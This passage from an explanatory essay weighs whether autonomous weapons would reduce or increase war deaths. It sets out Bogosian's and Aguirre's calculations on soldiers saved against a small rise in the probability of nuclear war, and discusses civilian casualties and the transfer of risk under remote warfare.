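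Bogosian also points out that remotely operated vehicles would protect soldiers just as well, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone would achieve little. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues, however, that remotely operated weapons need human operators and are vulnerable to jamming, so a country can't use them on the same scale as autonomous ones. Walsh and Schulzke note that autonomy gives no extra protection to pilots who are already far from the battlefield. That is true of an American flying a Predator from Nevada, but a Ukrainian pilot in a cellar near the front would be much safer if the drone could fly itself.

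Bogosian doubts that governments would be careless with expensive machines. He calculates that robots would increase total deaths only if governments saw the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thinks either outcome is possible, with robots doing more good in wars of national defence and more harm in foreign interventions.

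### Soldiers saved and nuclear war

Aguirre thinks the effect on ordinary wars hardly matters compared with the effect on nuclear war. He calculates the expected deaths from a nuclear war by multiplying the number of people it would kill by its probability, then asks what would happen if autonomous weapons made such a war slightly more likely.

He assumes that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people, and cites estimates of 0.5 to 20 per cent for the probability of one over the next few decades. He then supposes that autonomous weapons raise this probability by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 per cent.

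Bogosian replied with an estimate of the lives that automation might save. Wars involving states were then killing about 87,000 people a year. If automation cut these deaths by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years. The second row below shows the middle values he suggested for Aguirre's inputs.

| Deaths in a nuclear war | Probability | Extra expected deaths if the probability rises by a tenth | Relative rise that would cancel out 650,000 lives saved |
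|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 500,000 | 13% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 40 million | 0.16% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 140 million | 0.05% |

At Aguirre's lowest figures, the benefits of automation would slightly outweigh the harm even if it made nuclear war a tenth more likely. At the middle figures, a rise in the probability of nuclear war from 10 per cent to 10.02 per cent would cancel the benefit. Bogosian conceded that the risk of nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects, but he thought a rise of a tenth was too pessimistic.

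Changing the number of soldiers saved makes little difference to the result. Wars have killed many more people since 2022, but even with 300,000 deaths a year, the break-even point in the middle row would rise only to about 0.6 per cent. The result depends mainly on how automation changes the probability of nuclear war, especially on whether that probability rises or falls.

Lin-Greenberg's two effects change that probability in opposite directions. Suppose automation makes crises between nuclear powers 50 per cent more common, but makes each one 30 per cent less likely to end in nuclear war. The overall probability rises by 5 per cent, which adds 20 million expected deaths in the middle row. If each crisis instead becomes 40 per cent less likely to end in nuclear war, the overall probability falls by 10 per cent, and automation prevents 40 million expected deaths. We can't determine which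 case is closer to the truth from seven wargames about a reconnaissance plane.

Aguirre treats this uncertainty as a reason for caution, but caution doesn't clearly favour human soldiers if their deaths are part of what makes crises escalate. His calculation would also apply to any weapon that might slightly change the chance of nuclear war, and Bogosian suggested giving hypersonic missiles and AI cyberweapons the same scrutiny. Aguirre's argument is a strong reason to study escalation before building large automated forces, but it does not show that such forces would make escalation more likely.

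### Who would still die?

Even if robots replaced every soldier on both sides, wars would still kill civilians. Bogosian's 2017 calculation used an estimate that civilians make up half of war deaths. If robots saved all the soldiers and nothing else changed, the number of wars would have to more than double for total deaths to rise. If civilians make up 80 per cent of deaths, an increase of just over 25 per cent would be enough.

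The true share of civilians among war victims is hard to establish. In the discussion of *On AI Weapons*, his longer essay from 2019, Bogosian said civilians were a significant minority of victims on average. A critic wanted to give more weight to the wars with the most victims, and was especially concerned about wars like the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bogosian answered that the Iran–Iraq War would then dominate the average, and estimates of its death toll vary widely. Counting only people killed in the fighting would also miss many civilian deaths, because wars destroy hospitals and water supplies.

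When only one side has robots, the other side's soldiers still die. E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox* argues that remote warfare lets Western states fight without losing their own people but transfers the risk to local populations. Groups such as Airwars and Amnesty International publicise the local deaths to make Western voters care about them. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that such scrutiny becomes harder when fewer people are on the battlefield to witness what the machines do.

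Gartzke expects automation to make governments less reluctant to attack civilians. To force an enemy to give in, a government has to threaten something the enemy cares about. If destroying the enemy's robots doesn't hurt it enough, its cities and power stations become more tempting targets. So do the people who build and repair the robots, many of whom would be civilians.
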